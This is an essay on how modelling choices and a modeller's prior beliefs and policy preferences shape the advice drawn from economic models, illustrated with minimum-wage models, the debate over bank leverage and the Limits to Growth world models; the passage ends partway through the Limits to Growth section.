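# How modelling choices let a modeller's priors shape a model's recommendations

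## How assumptions in a model become advice

A model is a simplified, explicit account of how something works, from which people draw conclusions. Engineers put a small wooden car in a wind tunnel to learn how a full-sized one will behave in moving air. Economists write equations for buyers and sellers to learn what a tax or a wage law would do, and governments use the answers when they set taxes, climate targets and rules for banks. No model can include everything, so the modeller has to decide what to leave out and how far to simplify the rest. The evidence often doesn't settle several of these decisions, and the modeller can then make them according to their own beliefs and wishes. The people who receive the advice usually see the conclusion without the decisions behind it.

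### From assumptions to a recommendation

A family wants to reach a lunch 240 kilometres away by noon. One of them assumes the car will average 80 kilometres an hour, works out that the drive will take three hours, and tells the others to be in the car at nine. The assumption about speed led to a result (three hours), and the result led to a recommendation (leave at nine).

An *approximation* is a simplification of something the model includes. The family's model assumes a steady 80 kilometres an hour, although the real speed varies all morning. The *included entities* are the people, institutions, goods, processes and effects that a model represents. The family's model includes a car and a road but no bridge, so its answer is three hours whether the bridge is open or shut. A *parameter value* is a number that the modeller has to supply, such as the 80 here. Changing it to 60 makes the drive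 four hours. A *specification* is one complete set of choices for a statistical analysis, covering the variables, sample, functional form (the shape of the relationship, such as a straight line) and method. If the family wanted to estimate its speed from a log of old trips, it would have to decide whether to count holiday weekends, whether to include a term for rain, and whether to use the mean or the median. Each full set of answers is one specification. A choice is a *degree of freedom* when a competent person could defend more than one answer.

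Philosophers of science often use "approximation" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes one proposal that separates it from idealisation. An approximation is an inexact description of a real object, such as the statement that the pendulum on the wall takes roughly two seconds to swing. An idealisation involves reasoning about an imaginary object that stands in for the real one, such as a pendulum whose bob is a single point on a weightless string. The difference matters little for tracing how assumptions turn into advice, so "approximation" can cover both.

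The list of entities a model includes deserves more attention than it usually gets. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, give a formal account of economic modelling in which the modeller starts with a finite set of entities, then assigns them properties and relations. One of their examples is a bank run with two depositors, who can each withdraw their money or leave it in. This model can show why one depositor's fear that the other will withdraw can empty a bank, but not what a central bank's promise to lend would do, because it includes no central bank. Omissions of this kind were prominent in criticism of economics after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Contested Modeling*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki reports that the economist Joseph Stiglitz complained that if the standard models of the whole economy had been correct, the major recessions and crises economists wanted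 to understand could not have happened.

Mäki treats a model as a stand-in that someone uses for a purpose and an audience, along with a commentary that explains what the stand-in is good for. The commentary is easily lost before the result reaches a minister, so an estimate of "three hours, if the road is clear" can be passed on as "three hours".

The recommendation also depends on how much the family minds being late compared with sitting about for half an hour before lunch. No calculation about cars can supply that preference. Given the same estimate, a family that dreads being late leaves at half past eight.

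### Two models of one labour market

Suppose an official observes a town where 60 people work at a wage of 10 an hour. The official also knows that labour supply is w = 4 + 0.1L, where L is the number of workers and w is the hourly wage needed to attract them. Each increase of 1 in the wage attracts ten more workers, and a wage of 10 attracts 60. The official has to advise the government on whether to introduce a minimum wage of 12.

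In model A, many employers compete for workers, and each takes the going wage as given. They hire until an extra worker is worth no more to them than the wage, which gives a demand for labour of w = 16 - 0.1L. Supply meets demand where 4 + 0.1L = 16 - 0.1L, so L is 60 and the wage is 10, which matches what the official saw.

Model B has a single employer who sets the wage, which economists call monopsony. To attract one more worker, the employer must raise the wage for everybody already on the payroll. The total wage bill is w times L, or 4L + 0.1L², and the cost of an extra worker is the rate at which that bill grows, 4 + 0.2L. Let the value of an extra worker be 22 - 0.1L. The employer hires until value and cost are equal, 22 - 0.1L = 4 + 0.2L, which again gives 60 workers. A wage of 10 is enough to attract them, so model B reproduces the observation too.

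Under model A, a minimum wage of 12 reduces employment from 60 to 40, because employers hire only until 12 = 16 - 0.1L. Eighty people would like to work at that wage, so half of them find no job. Under model B, the same minimum wage raises employment from 60 to 80. The employer must pay everyone at least 12 anyway, so hiring another person no longer means giving the rest a raise. Each extra worker therefore costs only 12 until no one else is willing to work at that wage, which happens after the 80th worker, who is worth 14 to the employer. Hiring one more would mean raising everyone's pay above 12, at a total cost of about 20 for a worker worth less than 14, so the employer stops there.

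The numbers are invented, but the contrast is standard in economics teaching. *Monopsony and the Minimum Wage*, a page of Lumen Learning course material, says that a minimum wage above the market level reduces employment under competition but may raise it under monopsony.

The official cannot use the observation to choose between the two models, because both fit it exactly. Milton Friedman (1966) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, that if one hypothesis is consistent with the evidence, infinitely many are. His example was a commodity tax that raises the price by the full amount of the tax. Competition with a flat supply curve would produce that, and so would monopoly with constant costs and a demand curve of the right shape. More evidence can rule some candidates out. In the town, somebody could try to measure what the 60th worker adds to output, which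 is 10 in model A and 16 in model B. Until somebody does, the official has to choose between the models on some other basis.

Let p be the probability that model B is the right guide to this town. The expected change in jobs is then

20p - 20(1 - p) = 40p - 20.

At p = 0.5 this is zero. If only jobs matter, the official should recommend the minimum wage when p is above 0.5 and advise against it when p is below 0.5. An official who reports only model A's result, "20 jobs lost", gives the advice that follows from p = 0, and one who reports only model B's result gives the advice that follows from p = 1. Either official could do this without ever thinking about p, and few people would defend a value of 0 or 1 if asked for one directly.

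The economist Charles Manski calls two such reports "dueling certitudes", meaning contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions and express no doubt. Reporting a single number is tempting because a minister can act on it more comfortably than on a range. But under what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, an inference becomes less believable as the analyst's assumptions get stronger. To predict somewhere between 20 jobs lost and 20 gained, an analyst need only assume that one of the two models is right, whereas predicting 20 lost requires assuming that model A is the right one.

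The choice of model doesn't matter equally for every proposal. The table repeats the calculation for other minimum wages in the same town.

| Minimum wage | Workers in model A | Workers in model B | Value of p at which expected job change is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 50 | 70 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 30 | 90 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 20 | 80 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 10 | 70 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 0 | 50 | none: both models lose jobs |

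At a minimum wage of 14, an official needs to be two-thirds sure of model B before recommending the law on grounds of jobs. At 17, the official's confidence in model B doesn't matter, because employment falls under either model. Gilboa and colleagues say a theory predicts an outcome only if, as in this last case, every plausible way of modelling the situation leads to it. If only some do, the theory can still be used to criticise an argument. Model B is enough to refute the argument that a minimum wage of 12 must reduce employment, even if nobody knows whether the town has a single dominant employer.

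A defence of model A has to fit its particular assumption, so it doesn't help the official much to say, correctly, that all models simplify. Mäki separates four things that a modeller might mean by keeping a false assumption. Here, "employers take the wage as given" might mean that employers' power over wages is too small to matter, that the model applies only to towns where this is so, that the assumption makes the mathematics easier, or that a later version will drop it. Either of the first two meanings, if true of this town, would justify the advice against the law. The other two wouldn't, because the direction of the answer depends on employers' power over wages, which the assumption removes.

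### Belief and preference

The advice about the minimum wage depended on two things the official supplied. One was p, a *prior belief*, which is what the modeller thought true before seeing the evidence at hand. The other was the rule that only jobs count, which is a *policy preference* because it concerns what the modeller wants, not what the modeller thinks will happen. The word *priors* covers both, but they work differently and require different arguments.

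Suppose two officials both put p at 0.4. The one who counts jobs expects to lose 4 of them (40 × 0.4 - 20) and opposes the law. The other counts workers' total pay, which starts at 600 an hour, falls to 480 under model A and rises to 960 under model B. The expected change is 480p - 120, a gain of 72, so this official supports the law and would do so at any p above 0.25. The two agree about every fact and every probability, so more research into who employs whom might never bring them together. Suppose instead that two officials both count only jobs but put p at 0.3 and 0.7. They expect a loss of 8 and a gain of 8, so they also end up on opposite sides, but a good study of the town could settle their disagreement. A minister who sees only the officials' recommendations can't tell which kind of disagreement they have.

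Friedman suggested that most disagreements over economic policy, at least among disinterested citizens in the Western world, come from different predictions about a policy's effects. In his main example, the minimum wage, he wrote that supporters and opponents both wanted workers to have a living wage but disagreed about whether the law would deliver it, so progress in economics could in principle bring them closer. The debate has continued through decades of studies, as even a critic of minimum wages concedes in the Cato Institute's *Was Friedman Wrong about Minimum Wage*.

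Some direct evidence also counts against his judgment. For *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) surveyed 65 specialists in labour economics and 69 in public economics at leading American research universities. They asked for the economists' opinions on policies, their numerical estimates of the economic quantities that should inform those policies, and their values, such as how much weight to give equality against efficiency. Policy positions were usually more closely related to values than to the estimates. The labour economists disagreed widely about raising the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour), the middle half of their answers ran from 37 to 76.

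The survey doesn't quite refute Friedman. Respondents may have read the same question in different ways, and Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that such noise could make the link between estimates and policies look weaker than it is. They also discuss the objection that values and beliefs are hard to separate. Someone who thinks that redistribution does great damage to the economy may say that equality matters little, and mean only that pursuing it does too much harm. Fuchs and colleagues aren't persuaded by this objection, but say that it is difficult to devise a test that would settle it. It seems safe to conclude that differences in values explain much of the disagreement over policy, even among experts. Evidence could not remove some of these differences, such as those over how much a loss to a poor household should weigh against the same loss to a rich one.

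### Why a stated prior is legitimate

It may seem improper for an adviser to use a prior belief at all. In Bayesian reasoning, which treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence arrives, there is no way to do without one. The rule for two competing models is short:

odds on B after the evidence = odds on B before × (probability of the evidence under B ÷ probability of the evidence under A).

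For the town with 60 workers at a wage of 10, both models predict the observation exactly, so the last factor is 1 and the official's odds on the two models don't change. Data that fit both models equally well can't help the official choose between them, so an official who claims to have let the data decide has relied on a prior without noticing.

Such a belief may rest on information, such as how many firms advertise jobs in the town or what happened after a wage law in a similar place, and ignoring that information would make the advice worse. Others may weigh it differently, which is the reason to state p openly. Suppose a new study finds a result three times as probable under model B as under model A. For an official who started at p = 0.2, the odds go from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, so p rises to about 0.43 and the expected change is still a loss of about 3 jobs. For an official who started at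 0.4, the odds go from 2 to 3 to 2 to 1, so p rises to about 0.67 and the expected change becomes a gain of about 7 jobs. After this study, an official expects a gain only if their starting belief was above 0.25. Readers who can see these numbers can put in their own starting belief and find out whether to expect a gain or a loss.

None of that is possible if the report contains only model A, because the report has no p for the reader to change. And if p were exactly 0, no evidence could raise it, since multiplying odds of zero by any number gives zero.

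A preference does even more harm when it is presented as a belief. Suppose the official who cares about total pay believes that p is 0.4, but knows that the minister cares only about jobs. At 0.4, the model shows a loss of 4 jobs. The official enters 0.6 instead, and the model shows a gain of 4. The minister then approves a law they would have rejected if the official had used 0.4. The official's values have decided the matter, and the minister had no reason to look for them in a probability.

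One difficulty with the Bayesian picture, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises, is how anyone can give a positive probability to an idealised model they know is false. In the example, we can avoid this by reading p modestly, as the probability that employment in the real town will respond to the law roughly as it does in model B. That probability can be high even though no employer fits the equations. A more practical difficulty is that people state their beliefs badly. Fuchs and colleagues asked their economists for ranges that they were 95 per cent sure contained the true value. For most questions, a large share of the ranges did not contain even the average of the other economists' best estimates. A stated prior may well be overconfident, but other people can at least see that and correct for it.

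### Three ways in

A modeller's preference, or an unexamined belief, can influence the choice of model in at least three ways, which differ in what the modeller knows about that influence.

The plainest case is *deliberate selection*, in which the modeller knows which recommendation is wanted and picks assumptions that produce it. Manski calls this "conflating science and advocacy" and lists it among the practices behind false certainty. It doesn't require lying. Model A and model B are both respectable, so an official who chose one for its conclusion can defend it in the same words as an official who chose it for its realism. The finished report may be identical in both cases, so reading it closely is a poor way to detect selection.

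*Unnoticed steering* does not require intent. Friedman thought that laymen and experts alike are "inevitably tempted" to fit their factual conclusions to strong views about what ought to be done, and to reject conclusions whose implications they dislike. He offered this as an observation and did not measure it, but it could happen to an honest person. An official who hopes that the minimum wage will help runs model A and is surprised to get a loss of 20 jobs. The official checks the work, remembers that one firm dominates the town, and switches to model B, which gives a gain of 20. That looks right, so the official stops checking. A colleague with the opposite hopes would have stopped after model A. Both would have followed good practice at every step, and their preferences would have affected only when they stopped checking.

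*Training* can produce the same result in someone who has no view about minimum wages. Mäki writes that the dominant framework in recent economics usually requires agents who optimise and markets that reach equilibrium, and that economists prize structures they can reuse across topics and have been slow to import ideas from sociology or psychology. A student who has solved model A a hundred times will use it for the town as well. Schools also differ over method. When Fuchs and colleagues asked labour economists which studies of job training they would trust more, three-quarters favoured experiments that assign people to training at random, while a sizeable minority strongly preferred estimates built on an explicit economic model of behaviour. A school's habits may be justified. If model A has worked in most towns, starting with it is sensible, as long as someone checks whether it suits this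 one.

Inferring a modeller's motive from a model's result is usually a mistake. Mäki's list of the reasons critics give for bad models includes ideological bias, but also poor data, weak testing, mistaken background theory and the attraction of easy mathematics. Selection, steering and training also call for different remedies. Requiring modellers to commit to a method before they know the results makes selection and steering harder. It does little about training, because a whole school can commit in advance, in good faith, to the model it always uses. To address training, somebody from outside the school has to build an alternative model.

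The example of the town of 60 workers was built so that the choice of model decides the answer. A real model may contain dozens of choices, many of which hardly change the answer, and nobody can tell which ones matter just by inspecting the model. The next nine cases test how much each choice matters.

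## A theory of bank debt and the assumptions behind it

Banks rely on borrowed money far more than other companies do. A bank with assets of 100 might owe 90 to depositors and other lenders, and its shareholders have put in the other 10. Regulators call the shareholders' part *capital* (or equity), and economists call heavy reliance on debt *leverage*. Capital is money the bank can lend or invest, not cash set aside in a vault. Admati (2012), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, compared it to a homeowner's down payment, which goes into the house.

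Losses fall on shareholders first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails to repay its lenders. After the 2008 crisis, many economists wanted regulators to demand much more capital, and some argued that this would be cheap. Their argument started from a theorem Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller published in 1958. As Brookings' *Higher bank capital requirements would come at a price* explains, a firm under idealised conditions can replace debt with shares without changing its total cost of funding. Shareholders want a higher return than lenders, but the gap narrows when the firm owes less, because its shares are safer. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig concluded in 2013 that raising banks' minimum capital from 3 to 25 per cent of assets would cost society nothing. In *Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks* (2013), DeAngelo and Stulz replied that the theorem leaves out one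 of the main things banks do.

### What the model contains

A deposit is useful because its owner can get the full amount back at any moment. People accept a lower interest rate in return, and economists call the difference a liquidity premium. DeAngelo and Stulz built a model around this premium. In the model, firms, households and banks trade freely in a market where they can insure against any risk. Other people cannot reach that market and want a safe place for their money. Banks take deposits from these people and back the deposits with safe portfolios assembled in the market. Running a bank costs more as it grows, so banks stop expanding before competition eliminates the premium.

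The model excludes taxes, deposit insurance, conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and pay schemes that reward borrowing. It also excludes bank failure, though less visibly. Banks in the model can hedge every risk, and they do so because only perfectly safe debt earns the premium. The model therefore has no defaults, runs or financial crises.

In the 2014 revision, *Liquid-claim production, risk management, and bank capital structure*, the shareholders' gain W is

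W = (xθ + φz)I - C,

where x is the share of funding that comes from debt, θ the liquidity premium as a fraction of the market interest rate, I the bank's assets, φz its extra profit on loans, and C the present value of its running costs. Raising x adds to W at the rate θI. Suppose the market rate is 4 per cent and depositors accept 3, so that θ is a quarter. Replacing a million of shareholders' money with deposits then saves the bank 10,000 a year, whether it already has a little debt or a lot. Nothing in the equation makes the next million of debt less attractive than the last, so the best x is 100 per cent. Shares in a bank with unusually low costs would still be worth something, because of its future profits, but all the money it raised would be debt.

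### How the result reached the debate on capital rules

In a June 2013 summary, DeAngelo and Stulz wrote that limits on leverage make sense for real banks, which cannot hedge perfectly. But they advised caution, because severe limits might reduce the supply of safe deposits or push the business into "shadow banks", which do similar work outside the rules. In the August version of the paper, they described the model as "silent" on whether such limits are warranted.

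Summaries of the paper mostly left out these qualifications. In September an article on bank capital in *The Economist* reported that DeAngelo and Stulz had shown banks to be better off with high leverage. In December Joshi (2013) condensed that article for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, in *Capital Punishment (Digest Summary)*, and wrote that DeAngelo and Stulz's paper "recommends banks be highly levered". In their 2014 revision, DeAngelo and Stulz stated outright that the result "is not a policy recommendation". They had changed the title to *High Bank Leverage, Risk Management, and Liquid-Claim Production* in October 2013, but the subtitle of the version published in 2015 repeated the original title's claim that high leverage is optimal for banks.

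They did defend starting from a model in which safe deposits have value. The Modigliani-Miller theorem gives no value to safe deposits, so anyone who begins there and then adds the harms of debt will find no reason for a bank to borrow. Their model shows that banks might borrow heavily even if no tax break or guarantee encouraged them to. This refutes the argument that high leverage must be a symptom of distorted incentives, but it doesn't establish how much debt a real bank should have. Refuting an argument this way is the critical use of theory that Gilboa and colleagues describe.

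The 2014 paper also has an argument about cost that doesn't need the idealised model. Admati and Hellwig had said that banks could keep all their deposits, sell new shares and invest the proceeds. DeAngelo and Stulz calculate that banks would have to grow by 29 per cent to cut debt from 90 to 70 per cent of assets this way. For American commercial banks in 2013, that would have meant buying about $4 trillion of assets, roughly a fifth of the value of the US stock market. DeAngelo and Stulz doubted that expansion on this scale would be free, since it could make banks that are already too big to fail even bigger. This seems a fair challenge to a claim of zero cost. But the expansion may still be worthwhile, and they accept that regulators should weigh its cost against the benefit of fewer crises.

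### Cherry picking, the bookshelf and the filter

Pfleiderer (2014), a finance professor at Stanford, made the bank paper his leading example of a misused model in *Camaleones*, the Spanish edition of his essay *Chameleons*. He starts from the fact that a skilled theorist can derive a very wide range of results by choosing suitable assumptions. He calls this *theoretical cherry picking*, because it resembles keeping only the data that support a conclusion. A theorist can do it unintentionally. Working backwards from a result can also be respectable, and Pfleiderer praises Modigliani and Miller for showing what would have to be true for debt not to matter. He argues that the existence of a model with a given conclusion is very weak evidence for that conclusion.

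A *bookshelf model* is a logically correct argument that certain results follow from certain assumptions. It can sharpen intuition or serve as a component of later models. Before using it to guide policy, people should pass it through a *filter* of background knowledge, asking whether its assumptions fit what they already know about the world and whether it omits anything of first-order importance. A model becomes a *chameleon* when its users skip this step, present it as informative about the world, and answer challenges to its assumptions by saying that it is only a theoretical exercise. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, highlights a passage in which Pfleiderer describes how this happens. An economist called Q proves that X follows from some assumptions, other people write "Q shows that X", and eventually readers take X for a plausible statement about the world.

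Pfleiderer parodies the bank model with an invented paper by "Bacardi and Mondavi" on why high alcohol consumption is optimal for humans. The paper includes the pleasant buzz but leaves out liver disease and drunk driving, and it concludes that people should drink during all their waking hours.

A simpler calculation shows how much leaving out a cost can change a model's recommendation. The numbers are illustrative and come from neither paper. Let D be the share of a bank's assets that debt pays for, and suppose debt brings a yearly benefit of bD, as a percentage of assets. If debt has no cost, the best D is 100 per cent. Now add a cost of cD²/2 for the risk that the bank fails and damages others. The net benefit, bD - cD²/2, rises until cD = b, so the best D is b/c, or 100 per cent if b is larger than c. In the table, b is 1 per cent.

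| Cost parameter c | Best debt share D | Net benefit at best D (% of assets) | Net benefit at 100% debt (% of assets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.25% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.10 | -1.50 |

Leaving out the cost is harmless if c is 1 per cent, because the advice stays the same. At 1.25 per cent the omission changes the advice, but following the wrong advice loses very little. At 5 per cent, following it turns a small gain into a serious loss. A critic who objects that a model omits something therefore also needs some idea of how large the omitted thing is. Similarly, if b is set at zero, as in the Modigliani-Miller theorem, the best amount of debt is none as soon as c is above zero. Leaving out either b or c affects the advice in the same way as a very confident prior belief that it is zero.

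Estimates of actual costs and benefits bear on the rule far more directly than either theorem. FinRegRag's *Let's Kill the "Bank Capital Kills the Economy" Talk* reports one, in which its author and a co-author found that the benefits of raising capital from 4 to 15 per cent of assets almost always match or exceed the costs, even if capital is expensive.

Readers might reasonably be wary of both sides because of their backgrounds, though these don't make either side's argument wrong. Stulz disclosed that he sat on the board of a bank affected by capital requirements and did paid work for financial institutions. Pfleiderer had co-written *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2010), which argues that bank equity is not expensive.

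### Friedman's defence and its limits

A theorist who dislikes the filter can appeal to Friedman, who argued in a 1953 essay that economists should judge a hypothesis by whether it predicts things they have not yet observed, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. In his view, complete realism is impossible, and a good theory explains a lot with a little, so its assumptions will always be descriptively false. The only way to tell whether they are realistic enough is to see whether the theory predicts well enough for the purpose at hand. In his best-known example, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he solves the equations of motion, although he doesn't.

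This argument is persuasive where predictions can fail quickly and often. Pfleiderer points out that a billiard player who practises for 10,000 hours at 100 shots an hour has run a million experiments and seen the result of each almost at once. A company's finance director makes a few big decisions about debt in a year and may never learn whether they were right, so we have much less reason to expect the director to behave as if solving the equations in a finance journal.

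Pfleiderer also argues that nobody judges models by their predictions alone. If researchers try enough formulas, some will predict inflation well by luck, and some of those will keep doing so for several more years. One might be based on the height of the previous year's Oscar-winning actors. Economists would still reject it, because they know too much about how firms set prices to believe it.

Theories are harder to judge when no decisive test is available. According to one popular theory, banks should depend on short-term debt because the threat of a run disciplines their managers. People told Pfleiderer that the evidence on this theory was still inconclusive, and he asked them what evidence would settle the matter. Most had no answer. Some suggested finding an event that suddenly changed how much short-term debt banks had, but such an event would probably change other things too, and nobody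 could tell which change had affected the managers.

Background knowledge can still help. In 2012 JP Morgan lost $6.2 billion on the "London Whale" trades, and its creditors did not run. Pfleiderer reasons that if a loss of that size didn't start a run, fear of a run can hardly be what stops the bank's managers from taking a similar sum for themselves. This doesn't prove the point, because, as he acknowledges, creditors may have stayed calm in the expectation that the government would rescue the bank. But the theory's supporters still need to explain how the threat of a run restrains managers at a large modern bank.

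Banks' high leverage cannot settle the dispute over the DeAngelo-Stulz model, because other models predict it too. In *The Leverage Ratchet Effect* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2013), which Pfleiderer co-authored, shareholders resist reducing debt even when doing so would raise the firm's total value. Both models predict heavily indebted banks, but only in the ratchet model is their debt a sign that something has gone wrong.

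Pfleiderer acknowledges that his filter consists of prior beliefs. He says in one place that the Oscar formula deserves a prior of zero and in another that it deserves one of "essentially zero". The second is better, because no evidence could change a prior of zero. He answers the charge of subjectivity by saying that the alternative is to treat actors' heights and central banks as equally likely causes of inflation. That is a good answer about actors' heights, but it helps less with the bank model, because competent economists disagree about which omitted factors are of first-order importance, and a filter can't resolve a disagreement about what belongs in it. People who use the filter can still be asked to say which omission they object to and why, so that others can check the claim.

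How strictly to judge an assumption depends on the model's use. Paul Krugman commented on the essay that the question to ask of an assumption is "Is it realistic enough for what I'm trying to do?" (reproduced by the Japanese blogger himaginary in *カメレオン*, 2014). Perfect hedging may be realistic enough for explaining why banks borrow more than carmakers, but not for setting a capital rule, whose main purpose is to deal with the losses that perfect hedging rules out.

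### Results that survive a change of assumptions

A theorist can replace an assumption and see whether the result changes, rather than argue about whether the assumption is true. The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni distinguish three kinds of assumption in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), an influential account of this practice. *Substantial* assumptions describe the causal mechanism that the modeller wants to make claims about. *Galilean* assumptions, named after Galileo's way of ignoring friction, remove other influences so that the mechanism can be studied alone. *Tractability* assumptions are there only to make the mathematics solvable, and it is often unclear what it would mean for them to be true of the world.

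Tractability assumptions are worrying because a result might depend on one of them without anybody noticing. This is less likely if several models share a mechanism, make different tractability assumptions and all give the same result. Kuorikoski and colleagues claim that such agreement adds support for the result. They don't claim that it replaces data, since the evidence that the mechanism exists has to come from elsewhere.

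DeAngelo and Stulz offer a check of this kind. They get a liquidity premium by splitting the economy into two markets, but say that high leverage would also follow from assuming directly that people value deposits for their convenience. The split is therefore probably not what drives the result. The assumption of perfect hedging matters more. They say that allowing tiny imperfections would make no difference, which makes it sound like an assumption made for tractability. But when they discuss larger imperfections, banks still gain from issuing safe debt, though less strongly, and limits on leverage can benefit society, so the conclusion that regulation is unnecessary no longer holds.

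Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected to the general claim in *Buyer Beware* (2011). They argued that models that look like independent checks usually share idealisations that nobody has replaced, so the models may agree only because of those idealisations. Even a result that holds across many models doesn't show that the mechanism is at work in the world. They concluded that robustness analysis is good for discovering hypotheses but poor at confirming them. The bank case supports their conclusion, because if every version of the model left out bank failure, a regulator could learn nothing from their agreement about the cost of failure, however many ways one varied the mathematics of the liquidity premium.

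### Hanson's short list of models

In *Selection Bias in Economic Theory*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes to limit cherry picking by restricting the models theorists use for policy advice. He starts with a comparison to statistics. To learn how alcohol affects health, he would rather trust studies of other topics that include alcohol only as a background variable, because the researchers had less reason to care about the alcohol result. Theory has no equivalent, since theorists don't derive theorems as a by-product of working on something else. He therefore suggests that they base policy advice only on a small range of standard models, namely supply and demand with externalities (effects on third parties) and transaction costs. He thinks these models can support heavy regulation or very little, depending on the facts. He accepts that this would mean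 ignoring much of what theorists know, because outsiders cannot tell real insight from convenient assumptions.

Dani Rodrik draws nearly the opposite lesson from the misuse of models. According to Naked Capitalism's *Why the Problem Is Economics, Not Economists* (2018), he thinks good economics means picking the right model for the situation. Making that choice requires the discretion Hanson distrusts.

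Hanson's rule would probably have improved the argument about bank debt. His framework covers both the convenience of deposits, which is a source of demand, and the damage from a bank failure, which is an externality, so the two sides would have had to argue about the size of each effect. But advisers could still choose the numbers. Commenters on Overcoming Bias pointed out that people can keep trying statistical methods until they get the result they want, and that a model known in advance makes it easier to see which statistics to manipulate.

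The standard would also carry priors. In the introductory version of supply and demand, buyers and sellers take prices as given, so an adviser who suspects that one employer dominates a town has to argue for an exception, while an adviser who believes in competition does not. Judging policies by economic efficiency usually means adding up gains and losses in money regardless of who receives them, which is a policy preference. *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* notes that many economists hold their discipline's common framework as a normative or even ideological position, so a committee of economists choosing the standard might not notice that it had taken such a position. The choice of standard can also decide the outcome. The Modigliani-Miller theorem was already the standard starting point in corporate finance, and a rule that admitted only standard models could have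 excluded DeAngelo and Stulz's objection that the theorem gives safe deposits no value.

A weaker rule would keep most of the benefit. Advisers could use a new model as long as they also reported the standard model's answer and identified the assumption that makes the two answers differ. For bank debt, they would have to say how much safe deposits are worth and how much a bank failure costs, and others could then dispute the figures.

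## The Limits to Growth models and their critics

In March 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972). Using a computer model, they concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and population and industrial capacity would then probably fall suddenly. They recommended deliberately stopping the growth of both. Within two years, three sets of critics had altered that model or its predecessor and made the collapse disappear.

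Adding a small omitted cost to the theory of bank debt changed the advice only slightly. An omission can matter more in a model built from feedback loops, because each year's results become the next year's starting point, so a small missing effect compounds over a century.

### World2 and World3

The study began with the Club of Rome, an informal group of industrialists, scientists and officials who thought the world's problems were too closely connected for governments to solve one at a time. In June 1970 Jay Forrester, an MIT professor who had built computer models of factories and cities, attended one of its meetings. On the flight home, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, he sketched a model of the world economy and environment. He published a developed version, World2, in his 1971 book *World Dynamics*.

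World2 has five stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down over time. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) lists them as population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. Each has an inflow and an outflow, such as births and deaths for population, except natural resources, which can only run down. Some links between the stocks reinforce growth, as when people invest part of what factories earn in more factories. Other links restrain it, because factories also use up resources and emit pollution, which harms food production and health. Forrester set many of these links by judgment and checked that the model followed the historical pattern from 1900 to 1970.

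A team of seventeen under Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows then expanded World2 into World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*. World3 covers the same five subjects in far more detail, with about 150 calculated variables by William Nordhaus's count in *Lethal Model 2* (1992). Hecox thought the two models had the same essential structure and conclusions, but an error in a World2 equation does not automatically refute World3. Robert Boyd and Nordhaus aimed their first critiques at World2. A group at the University of Sussex had early access to the technical description of World3, which the public had to wait more than two years to read.

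### How the collapse happens

The "standard run" of World3 assumes no major change in the physical, economic or social relationships that governed the past. Food, industrial output and population grow exponentially after 1970, until the shrinking stock of resources slows industry. Population and pollution keep rising for a while because of delays built into the model. Then food and medical services decline, the death rate rises and population falls. The modellers called this pattern "overshoot and collapse".

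*The Limits to Growth* also tested more favourable assumptions, including twice the natural resources, twice the agricultural production and no limit from pollution. With twice the resources, industry grew for longer, and pollution then caused the collapse. Even the most optimistic estimates of technology's benefits didn't postpone collapse beyond 2100. The runs that avoided it were those in which population and capital stopped growing. Forrester had also found in World2 that removing one restraint let growth continue until it met the next. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)*, published in Reason, he combined slower use of resources with faster investment, and population collapsed slightly sooner and more severely.

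Meadows and colleagues called their model imperfect and unfinished, but they did not expect revisions to change their broad conclusions. They wrote that, without major change in the present system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

### What the critics changed

Boyd's "World Dynamics", a note published in *Science* in August 1972, added technology to World2 as a further stock. Technology grew over time, raised food production and reduced the resources used and pollution produced per unit of output. With this change, the model produced lasting prosperity instead of collapse. Boyd was showing how a technological optimist would have built World2. Hecox cites the note for its account of the two "ideological poles" in the debate. If both poles can produce a working version of World2, its results can't be used to decide between them.

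In "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data" (1973), the Yale economist Nordhaus criticised Forrester mainly for not estimating the model's relationships from data. Nordhaus also changed the assumptions about population, technical progress and the replacement of scarce resources by other inputs, and found that the outcome depended on them.

Nordhaus's 1992 paper makes the same point with a model small enough to solve by hand. Output depends on labour, natural resources, land and capital, with elasticities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so 1 per cent more labour raises output by 0.6 per cent. Population grows by 1 per cent a year, the amount of land is fixed, capital keeps pace with output, and people use up 0.5 per cent of the remaining resources each year. Without technical progress, output per head must fall, because more people share the same land and a dwindling flow of resources. Technical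 progress offsets these drags if its yearly rate is greater than

(0.2 × 1%) + (0.1 × 0.5%) = 0.25%.

The table works out what Nordhaus's equation implies over a century.

| Technical progress per year | Change in output per head per year | Output per head after 100 years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | -0.31% | 73 |
| 0.25% | 0 | 100 |
| 1% | +0.94% | 255 |
| 2% | +2.19% | 891 |

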